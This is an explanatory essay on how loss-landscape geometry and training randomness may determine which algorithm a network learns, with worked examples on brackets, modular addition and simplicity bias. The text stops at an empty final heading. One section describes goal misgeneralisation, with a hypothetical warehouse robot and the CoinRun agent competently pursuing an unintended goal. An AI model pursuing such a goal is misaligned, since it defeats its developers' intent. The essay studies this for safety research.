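# How loss-landscape geometry may determine which algorithm a neural network learns, and what this says about its goals

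## Loss landscapes, training runs and learned algorithms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a score of how badly the network's outputs match a set of examples. The loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting the loss for every possible setting of the weights, with the loss as height. Modern networks have so many weights that many different low-loss settings fit the examples equally well. Some of these settings compute their answers by different methods, and some give different answers on inputs unlike any in the training data. According to one family of theories, the shape of the low-loss regions and the biases of the training method together determine which solution a training run finds and how often each solution appears across many runs. These theories also interest AI safety researchers because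 they might help predict what goals a trained system will pursue outside training.

### Training and the seed

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a deep learning system into four components: an architecture (the fixed chain of simple operations that uses the weights), a dataset, a loss, and a learning rule that includes random starting weights. The paper points out that researchers can record every weight and every step, but that the interactions between the components are hard to understand.

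Write w for the full list of weights and f(x; w) for the network's output on input x. With n training examples, each an input xᵢ and a desired output yᵢ, the training loss is

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on one example, for instance the squared difference between output and target. The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the downhill direction,

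w ← w − η∇L(w),

with the learning rate η setting the length of the step. Computing the slope over a whole dataset is expensive, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples. The steps become cheaper and noisier.

A training run is one pass through this procedure, from random starting weights to a finished network. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples. The seed often matters little if loss is the only measure. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a language model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across five runs with different seeds. Varying only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072. Five runs each are too few to rank these numbers, but either source of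 randomness alone appears to produce most of the spread.

Hardware can also introduce randomness. Processors that share a calculation may add rounded numbers in a different order each time. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, this effect alone gave a standard deviation of 0.047 in an image-quality score over 24 retrainings, compared with 0.438 when starting weights, data order and training noise all varied. But small disturbances can grow. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) cites two studies in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a very different final network. Two runs can therefore end with nearly equal scores but very different weights, which leaves open whether they have learned the same thing.

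### Weights, functions and algorithms

"The same thing" has at least three meanings. Two networks may have the same weight setting, an identical list of numbers. They may compute the same function, returning the same output for every input, whether or not it occurred in training. Or they may use the same algorithm, the procedure that leads from input to output. A person can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, or multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Both methods give the same answer for any upper limit, so they compute the same function with different algorithms.

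That many weight settings give one function is easy to check on a tiny network. Take one input x and two hidden units, each of which applies the ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1).

At x = 2 the first unit contributes 4 and the second −3, so the output is 1. Swapping the two units, along with every weight attached to them, changes the list of weights but not the sum. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 turns that unit into 0.2·ReLU(10x), which still contributes 4 at x = 2 and matches the old version at every other input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that a unit with incoming weights w, added constant b and outgoing weight a computes the same thing after the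 change (w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α), for any positive α.

Changes of this kind are weight-space symmetries. As *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) sets out, a layer of d hidden units has d! equivalent orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units. It also has d independent scaling factors. Swapping units preserves the network's output as long as they all apply the same operation, but rescaling requires an operation like the ReLU, for which multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten. Larger architectures have additional symmetries. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) gives an example from attention, the part of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that determines how much each piece of the input affects each other piece. Two of attention's weight matrices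 affect the output only through their product, so any invertible change to one can be cancelled by a compensating change to the other. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways in which particular ReLU networks acquire symmetries beyond swapping and rescaling.

Reordering hidden units cannot by itself make one solution more common than another, because every solution with d distinct hidden units in a layer has d! equivalent copies. Only a freedom to vary the weights that some solutions have and others lack could do that. Rescaling changes the steepness of the landscape around a solution while leaving the function identical. In the rescaled network above, a nudge of 0.1 to the first unit's outgoing weight changes the network's output ten times as much as it would have before rescaling. Steepness at a point therefore depends on the weights and not on the function alone.

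Algorithms are harder to identify than functions. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) looks inside networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and finds two different procedures that can produce the right sums. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both are versions of one more abstract scheme, related to the method of recovering a number from its remainders. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description keeps. Cognitive scientists face the same problem with the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the machinery that carries out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between procedure and machinery.

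In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations of how it worked. Several incompatible algorithms passed the usual interpretability tests perfectly, and a single algorithm could pass them at more than one location in the network. Nobody knows how far this applies to large networks, where no one can enumerate the candidates, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that a network has learned one identifiable algorithm. The cases that bear on goals are those where two candidate algorithms lead to different outputs on new inputs, and in those cases the network's behaviour can decide between them.

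### What the training loss leaves open

The loss L(w) depends on the network only through its outputs on the training inputs. If two weight settings give the same outputs on x₁ to xₙ, they have the same loss, however differently the networks behave on other inputs. More training steps do not change this, and a held-out test set cannot distinguish the two networks if it contains only inputs on which they agree.

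The tiny network shows how this happens. Suppose every training input lies between 0 and 1 and the target is always 2x. Leave the outgoing weight of the second unit open and call it a:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + a·ReLU(x − 1).

Below x = 1 the second unit outputs zero, so the network fits the data perfectly for every value of a. At x = 2 it returns 4 if a is 0, and 1 if a is −3. The slope of the loss with respect to a is also zero, so gradient descent never moves a from its starting value, and the network's behaviour beyond x = 1 depends only on the random seed. If the engineer keeps the same data and architecture but adds weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, a shrinks away whatever the seed, and the network continues almost exactly along the straight line.

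In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) study changes of this sort, which they call data-dependent symmetries. These preserve the loss on a finite batch of data, but not necessarily the function. Their automated search found symmetries in several architectures, including pretrained transformers.

Differences outside the training data can be far more structured than a bend in a line. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify strings of brackets, using only strings on which two rules agree. One rule asks whether there are as many opening as closing brackets, and the other asks whether they nest properly. A string such as ")(" satisfies the first rule but not the second, so it is out of distribution (OOD), meaning that it is of a kind that training did not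 cover. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the established term underspecification for any case where the training distribution does not single out one solution. They also hold that differences in OOD behaviour come from differences in internal algorithms.

Something other than the training loss must then determine which solution a run reaches. How training procedures influence the type of solution found is still "a key open question", according to *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026). The literature offers four main candidates for the determining factor.

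Volume is the most intuitive of them. If the settings that implement one solution fill more of weight space than those that implement another, a search that begins at random seems likelier to land among them. beren, in a LessWrong post marked as "pretty uncertain", argues that small differences in flatness produce enormous differences in volume in high dimensions. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley, the volume of settings within a given tolerance of the minimum is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the curvatures in all directions. If one valley's curvature is 1 per cent lower than another's in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about 150 times as large. With the millions of directions in a real network, the ratio becomes astronomical. The weak step in the argument is from volume to probability, because gradient descent follows a path rather than picking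 low-loss points at random.

Degeneracy is the freedom to change a solution's weights with little or no change in loss. In the toy network, for example, all of the idle second unit's weights can change somewhat without changing the training loss. In such directions the curvature is zero and the bowl formula breaks down. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, handles these cases with a quantity called the local learning coefficient, which is lower for more degenerate solutions. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) states the resulting principle that, among solutions of equal loss, the posterior (the probability distribution over weights after the data have been seen) favours the one with the lower coefficient. Applying this to ordinary training assumes that SGD finds what the posterior favours, which the paper calls "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

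The dynamics of training may override both. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a single equation, x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, with two non-negative unknowns, so that every point on a line segment is a solution. Idealised gradient descent on x₁ and x₂ directly, starting from zero, reaches (1/5, 2/5). If descent instead adjusts two numbers whose squares are x₁ and x₂, starting close to zero, it arrives near (0, 1/2). The equation and the error at each point (x₁, x₂) are the same in both cases, and only the coordinates in which descent takes its steps have changed. A tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well is called an implicit bias, and Zhao warns that it does not guarantee good generalisation.

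Chance accounts for whatever the random seed determines after the other three factors have had their effect. A process can be random from run to run and still have stable odds, as a loaded die does, so a geometric theory can be correct even if chance plays a role. Chance does limit how well such a theory can predict any single run.

### Goals that coincide in training

The points about brackets and bent lines also apply to systems that act. Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot by reinforcement learning, a method in which the system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its weights to obtain more. The robot is rewarded whenever it sets a parcel down at the dispatch desk, which in every training warehouse is under the only skylight. "Take parcels to the desk" and "take parcels to the brightest spot" therefore require the same movements and earn the same reward. In a building with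 its skylight over the canteen, the two goals would lead to different behaviour. A robot with the unintended goal would still steer round shelves and people just as skilfully, but it would take the parcels to the canteen.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues, outside training, a goal that fitted the training reward but was not the intended one. The best-known real case is an agent trained on the video game CoinRun. Its designers meant it to fetch a coin, but it ran to the end of the level. If a robot drove into the wall of the new building, that would be a failure of capability instead, because goal misgeneralisation requires competence.

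*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two weight settings that both perform well in training but differ in the test setting. Which of them a run produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions) and on random effects such as the starting weights. The paper identifies goals by behaviour alone. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can describe it as performing that task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or desires to reach it. On this definition, two robots that compute the same function by different algorithms have the same goals. Knowing the algorithm is still useful because nobody can run a network on every input, and a correct account of the algorithm is one way to predict the outputs that nobody has checked.

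### The two claims

The theory makes two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The first is that, for a given architecture, dataset and training method, the geometry of the loss landscape determines which algorithms appear across training runs and in what share of seeds. Read loosely, this is trivially true, because the landscape, the learning rule and the probabilities of each random draw together determine the probability of each final network. The claim becomes testable when someone measures a property of the competing solutions, such as their volume or degeneracy, and uses it to predict how many runs will reach each solution before counting them. It would count against the claim if two training methods produced very different mixes of algorithms on the same landscape, or if accidents early in a run mattered more than any property of the solutions.

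Trained networks may also vary less than the argument from underspecification suggests. Simon and colleagues review many findings that separately trained networks learn similar internal representations, even across architectures, and that this similarity increases as networks get larger and perform better. They add that the extent of the convergence is not fully known and partly depends on how one measures similarity.

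The second claim is that we can learn about goals from the mix of algorithms. If 70 per cent of seeds produce the desk-seeking robot and 30 per cent the light-seeking one, then someone who could compute those shares from the landscape would know the risk before building anything. This claim requires much more than the first, because the competing solutions must correspond to recognisable goals, and their shares must hold for systems so expensive that a developer trains them only once. Reinforcement learning complicates this further because, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note, the agent's actions determine what data it learns from next, so the landscape changes as the agent learns.

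## Networks trained alike that learn different algorithms

The bracket experiment by Li and colleagues is a clear case of networks that match in training and follow different rules elsewhere, because both candidate rules have exact definitions. In a string of n brackets, let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, and c(j) the number of closing brackets. A string satisfies the Equal-Count rule if

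o(n) = c(n).

It satisfies the Nested rule if, in addition,

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n,

which means that no bracket closes before its partner has opened. The string "(()())" satisfies both rules and "(()((" satisfies neither. The string "())(" satisfies only Equal-Count, because its first three symbols include two closing brackets and one opening bracket.

Half of the training strings were properly nested and the other half had unequal counts, so both rules classified every string correctly. The OOD test used 1,000 strings with equal counts and faulty nesting, the only kind on which the rules disagree. The researchers counted rejection as correct by convention, since nothing in the training data makes Nested the right rule. A score of 100 per cent therefore means that a network follows Nested, and 0 per cent means that it follows Equal-Count.

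### 270 transformers

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. Attention heads are parallel units that move information between positions in the string. The networks were trained with no weight decay or with a weight decay of 0.001 or 0.01. Each of the 18 combinations of depth, head count and weight decay was run 15 times, pairing each of five sets of starting weights with each of three data orders. All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings. Their scores on the OOD strings differed widely, and depth had a large effect.

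| Layers | Runs | Exactly 0% (Equal-Count) | About 55% (First-Symbol) | 90% or more (near Nested) | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |

The 18 networks in the First-Symbol column accept an OOD string if it begins with an opening bracket and reject it otherwise, a rule that nobody intended. This shortcut would mislabel half of the negative examples among strings like those used in training, so the networks must classify those strings some other way. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the networks later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. All 18 networks came from the 30 runs with one layer and no weight decay. Every one-layer network with weight decay learned Equal-Count.

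Weight decay favoured Equal-Count in networks with one or three layers and Nested in networks with two. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which regularisation simply selects "the simpler rule", since the two rules are the same at every depth. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the network's settings. Architecture also matters, since the LSTMs they trained, a type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, all scored above 60 per cent and none learned Equal-Count. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

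With all these settings fixed, changing only the random seed for the starting weights, or only the seed for the data order, often moved the OOD score by at least 10 percentage points, and the largest differences exceeded 90 points. The two seeds had about equal influence. Researchers have since used the same task to study how changes to the training data affect the rule that networks learn.

Li and colleagues take the clusters in their results as support for the view that a network either follows a rule or does not. The one-layer networks fit that description well, but the deeper ones fit it less well, since roughly 130 of the 180 scored between 10 and 90 per cent. Many of these follow neither rule cleanly, and a theory that predicts only the odds of a network learning Equal-Count rather than Nested would leave them out.

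### Split outcomes across hundreds of seeds

Fifteen runs per setting are too few to show the shape of a distribution. In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes the results were bimodal: one cluster of runs failed, another did well, and few fell in between. In the smallest networks every run failed. The successful cluster appeared abruptly once networks had three layers, or two heads per layer, and its share of the runs then grew gradually with size. Someone training one network per size could see a sudden jump in ability at a point determined partly by luck.

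Accuracy can create false clusters, because one wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the largest loss on any single symbol of each answer, which varies continuously, and still found the two clusters.

Failing to add longer numbers is a lack of capability and does not show that the network has learned a rival rule. The paper's experiment on English questions comes closer to the bracket case. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause: "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A cruder rule is to move whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, while the other sentences favoured one rule or the other in proportions the researchers controlled. They trained 80 networks per setting, each with a different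 random seed. When 90 per cent of the other sentences favoured the main-clause rule, the three-layer networks' scores on sentences that separate the rules formed a single cluster at around 70 per cent. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0, which means they had thoroughly learned the cruder rule. Some networks learned it even when all of the other sentences favoured the main-clause rule.

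A third experiment used pretrained language models from the Qwen2.5 family. Training many models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues gave the final attention layer and the output layer new random weights 80 times and continued training each copy. The new training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the data, the copies with half a billion weights split into two groups. One scored near zero because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, had no failing group at the same mixture. The distribution of loss on the training text across copies had a single smooth peak, so a developer could not have detected the split from the loss.

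Increasing model size thus removed the split in the exam experiment but made it more pronounced in the question experiment. The low-scoring networks in the exam experiment may have lacked a skill that a larger model has more room to acquire, while those in the question experiment may have learned a different but complete rule. Extra capacity does not by itself favour one complete rule over another. Two experiments cannot establish this explanation, and neither involved a model near the size of current commercial systems.

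### Underspecification in working systems

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had seen the same pattern earlier in BERT, an early Google language model trained on ordinary text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the examples. On the standard test, MNLI, they all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They also made many of the same mistakes. The 9,815 test examples included 6,526 that every copy got right and 526 that every copy got wrong.

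The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give wrong answers. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so that "The doctor was paid by the actor" would imply "The doctor paid the actor". On pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent across the networks.

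The contrast is less clear than in the bracket task. Guessing gives 50 per cent on HANS, so even the best copies drew the distinction only modestly well. Performance was reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of HANS. McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation in the sixth to the loss surface, which probably has many minima that attract a weakly biased learner equally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding that copies that generalised and copies that relied on word overlap lie in separate basins.

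D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat such results as instances of underspecification, which they judge by performance on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish it from a structural fault, where the wrong solution scores best on the data. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks help predict the diagnosis, so a network must use them to get the best score on such data, and every well-trained copy should share the fault.

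When training is underspecified, copies of a network that score alike on held-out data fail in different ways and to different degrees. D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They varied choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, and then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary held-out data does not cover. They found evidence of underspecification in every application.

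A theory of loss landscapes doesn't need to explain why a network learns a shortcut that the training data reward, because the data alone account for that. It does need to explain which solution a network learns when several score equally. D'Amour and colleagues write that a procedure sensitive only to the score will then return "an arbitrarily chosen predictor". Testing whether the odds of reaching each solution are predictable requires counting the training runs that reach it, and therefore deciding when two solutions are the same.

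### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is the best-studied case of that difficulty. The task is to compute (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. *The Clock and the Pizza* uses p = 59. The network gives each candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

Both procedures begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit. On an ordinary clock face p is 12, k is 1 and each hour takes up 30 degrees. The Clock procedure adds the two angles. To find 10 + 3 it adds 300 and 90 degrees, gets 390, and a full turn less leaves 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. A network can do this with the identity

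cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and the matching identity for the sine. These require it to multiply one input by the other, which attention makes possible. The logit for answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza procedure averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

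The direction of the midpoint from the centre gives half the angle of the sum, possibly turned through 180 degrees. Doubling the angle removes that ambiguity. For 10 + 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock again. Doubling requires only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a network can build an absolute value from two ReLU units. The resulting logit is

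Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 12 + 1 it is about 0.97, but for 10 + 3 it is 0.26, so the network gives the same answer with a weaker signal. For 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, the points in each pair are on opposite sides of the clock face, so both midpoints are exactly at the centre and the procedure cannot distinguish the two sums. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When the researchers restricted a Pizza network to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

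Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the layer of ReLU units doubles the angle. With s standing for w(a + b)/2, the exact result would come from the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over a full turn of φ. Each unit has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, so the layer approximates the integral as a sum. They confirmed this description in another 150 transformers.

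Because of the extra factor in the Pizza logit, the score of the correct answer should depend on a − b in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. *The Clock and the Pizza* tests for this with a measure called distance irrelevance, which runs from 0 to 1. A typical Pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical Clock network 0.85. In the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits from a single circle, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

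To see what makes a network use one algorithm rather than the other, the researchers added an adjustable setting to the attention mechanism. At 0, attention weighs all positions equally whatever the input, and at 1 it works normally. As they raised the setting, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher value. They think this is because normal attention supplies the multiplication that Clock needs, while greater width strengthens the ReLU layers that Pizza relies on. Near the boundary, they expect hybrid networks in which some circles use Clock and others use Pizza.

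These two procedures are far from the only ones. The comparison covers only networks that place numbers on clean circles. Just 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers did so, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those networks for future work.

### One algorithm or several

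The discovery of the Pizza procedure was evidence against the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* defends the hypothesis by describing the networks more abstractly. It models their computation on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder limits the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 belongs to both sets.

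When p is a prime such as 59, it has no factors besides 1 and itself, so exact cosets are unavailable. The paper instead uses approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Each ReLU unit is active only when the answer belongs to a particular approximate coset, and combining several frequencies gives the correct answer the highest score. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. On this account, Clock and Pizza implement the same strategy in different ways, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

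The researchers tested the account by replacing units with idealised sine waves, and many networks of different depths and types kept their accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, as the account suggests. But the researchers had started from the exact theorem and loosened it when they found frequencies that did not divide the modulus, so the account covers more networks partly because it rules out less.

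*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by several of the same researchers, makes the stronger claim that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. The researchers compared the shapes that groups of units form across hundreds of trained networks. Networks with normal attention, which should be Clocks, had the same disc-shaped representation as networks with constant attention. So did a trained Clock model downloaded from the original study. A simpler network that received a and b side by side formed a torus, the surface of a ring, and the disc is a flattened projection of that torus.

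This reading has to account for the measurements that first separated the two groups. Yip and colleagues had already found one way a Pizza network's outputs can resemble a Clock's. Their networks used weaker secondary frequencies, at twice each main frequency, to compensate for pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the circle, and this brought the logits closer to the Clock formula. Researchers would have to examine the networks' internals to tell whether a similar effect explains the supposed Clocks, since every network in the dispute adds correctly.

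Networks that learn the same algorithm can still spread it across different numbers of units, and so respond differently to damage or further training. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules. Every rule that led to good generalisation produced the same computation with sines and cosines, but the number of units used varied. Standard training used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in the first layer, while a modified version that evened out the size of the learning signal across units used about 254. These numbers varied little from seed to seed. The networks with more spread-out circuits withstood the deletion of units better, but those with more concentrated circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards.

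The bracket networks have a similar layered structure. Li and colleagues found attention heads that single out the places where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96 per cent of those with a head that did this on familiar strings scored above 50 per cent on the OOD strings. But about a third of the high-scoring networks had no such head. When they disabled the attention patterns, networks with one type of head became worse at following Nested, while networks with another type became better at it. The second type therefore interferes with the rule, even though having it predicts that a network will follow the rule.

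"The same algorithm across runs" is therefore meaningless unless we specify the level of description. With 59 numbers there are only 3,481 possible addition problems, and the networks that solve them all form one class if we compare outputs, several if we compare the shape of a representation, and more if we compare the number of active units. In the bracket task, the classification also depends on how strictly we judge outputs. A 90 per cent cut-off puts 28 of the 270 networks in the Nested class, but only three rejected every OOD string.

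To address questions about goals, a description of the algorithms must at least distinguish between Equal-Count and Nested networks, and between agents that behave differently outside training because of their seeds. Finer distinctions, such as the one between Clock and Pizza, do not affect the outputs on modular addition. They still matter when predicting from geometry which rule a network will learn, because a rule's share of weight space is the sum of the shares of all the circuits that implement it.

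## How much of weight space each solution occupies

The simplest geometric account of training is that a run is more likely to end in a solution that occupies more of weight space. Testing this requires a definition of volume that works even for infinitely large regions, because weight space is unbounded. Researchers therefore choose a probability distribution over weights, usually similar to the one used to set the starting weights, and measure a region's volume as the probability that a random draw lands in it.

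### From random weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use the term parameter–function map for the rule M that takes each weight setting w to the function M(w) it computes. If p(w) is the probability density of the random weights, the probability of drawing a network that computes f is

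P(f) = ∫ 1[M(w) = f] p(w) dw,

where 1[…] equals 1 if w computes f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the chance that an untrained network already computes f.

A single unit can have few enough settings to count by hand. Suppose it receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. Each weight, w₁ and w₂, can be −1, 0 or 1, and b can be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, with all 36 combinations equally likely. There are 16 possible functions of two binary inputs. Twelve of the 36 settings always output 0, and another twelve always output 1. The remaining twelve settings each compute a different function, including AND and OR, and no setting computes XOR or its opposite. So P(f) is 1/3 for "always 0" and 1/36 for AND.

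If two training examples require the output 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), fifteen settings fit them: the twelve that always output 0, and one each for AND, "copy x₁" and "x₁ but not x₂". All four functions fit the data perfectly, but drawing settings at random until one fits will produce "always 0" 80 per cent of the time.

Valle Pérez and colleagues made the same kind of count, by random sampling, for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven inputs allow 128 input strings and 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. In a sample of ten billion weight settings, some functions appeared many times, whereas if all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly be no repeats. The frequencies fitted a curve on which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common has a probability of about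 1 per cent. The curve spans about 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of this size can show only the first ten or so, and the rest is extrapolation.

The frequent functions were simple ones. The standard measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, in this case the function's list of 128 answers. Nobody can compute it in general, so the researchers substituted an estimate K(f) based on how far a compression algorithm can shorten the list. A result from algorithmic information theory then gives an upper limit,

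P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. Every increase of 1/a in complexity halves the limit, so it falls exponentially. The result requires that the parameter–function map be much easier to describe than a typical function, that it be nonlinear, that many weight settings share each function, and that the outputs not look like random noise. It does not prove that a network favours some functions over others, only that any such favouring must respect this limit. The evidence that networks do favour simple functions is experimental.

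This tendency is called simplicity bias, and here it exists before any training. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that it explains most of networks' ability to generalise, because real problems tend to have simple structure. Consistent with this, their small network generalised badly when the target function was complex. The bound is less useful for predicting which of two particular rules a network will favour. It gives the more complex rule a smaller maximum share of weight space whatever the network, yet in the bracket experiment the favoured rule changed with depth. This does not contradict the bound, since a simple function can occupy far less than its maximum share, but nobody could have predicted the change from the bound.

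### Does gradient descent sample by volume?

To get from untrained to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". If S is the training set and P(S) is the combined probability of all functions that fit it, drawing weights at random until they fit produces f with probability

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for every f that fits, and zero for the rest. This is the Bayesian posterior over functions. In the example of the single unit, it gives 12/15 for "always 0".

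The researchers first trained the seven-input network on 118 of its 128 inputs. Plain SGD did not reach zero error, so they used two variants. The variants found individual functions about as often as the posterior predicted, with some scatter, but the match was much worse when they assumed a narrower spread of random weights.

In a larger test, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, 2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated the training a million times, stopping each run once the network made no training errors. They identified each resulting function by its labels on 100 test images, which allow about 10³⁰ different functions. They estimated P_B by approximating random networks as a Gaussian process, which is exact only when the layers are infinitely wide.

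The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and random sampling. The two methods' probabilities for each of these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other architectures, datasets and training methods. They concluded that the parameter–function map is the main source of networks' inductive bias and that the training method makes smaller corrections.

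A tenfold error is small on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude but large when predicting how often networks will learn one rule rather than another. If two rules were estimated to fill equal volumes, an error of up to tenfold in their ratio would mean that one could appear in anywhere from 9 to 91 per cent of runs.

The agreement also depended on the data. After the researchers randomised 20 per cent of the training labels, the average error was 13.4 per cent for SGD and 5.8 per cent for random sampling. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3 per cent of the posterior but only 24.3 per cent of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the volume of a solution from its basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. They expect basin size to match volume when volumes differ enormously, because other influences are then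 too weak to matter, but random labels make the volumes more equal. By the same reasoning, volume should predict the outcome of training best when one solution dominates and worst when different seeds reach different solutions.

### Guess-and-check

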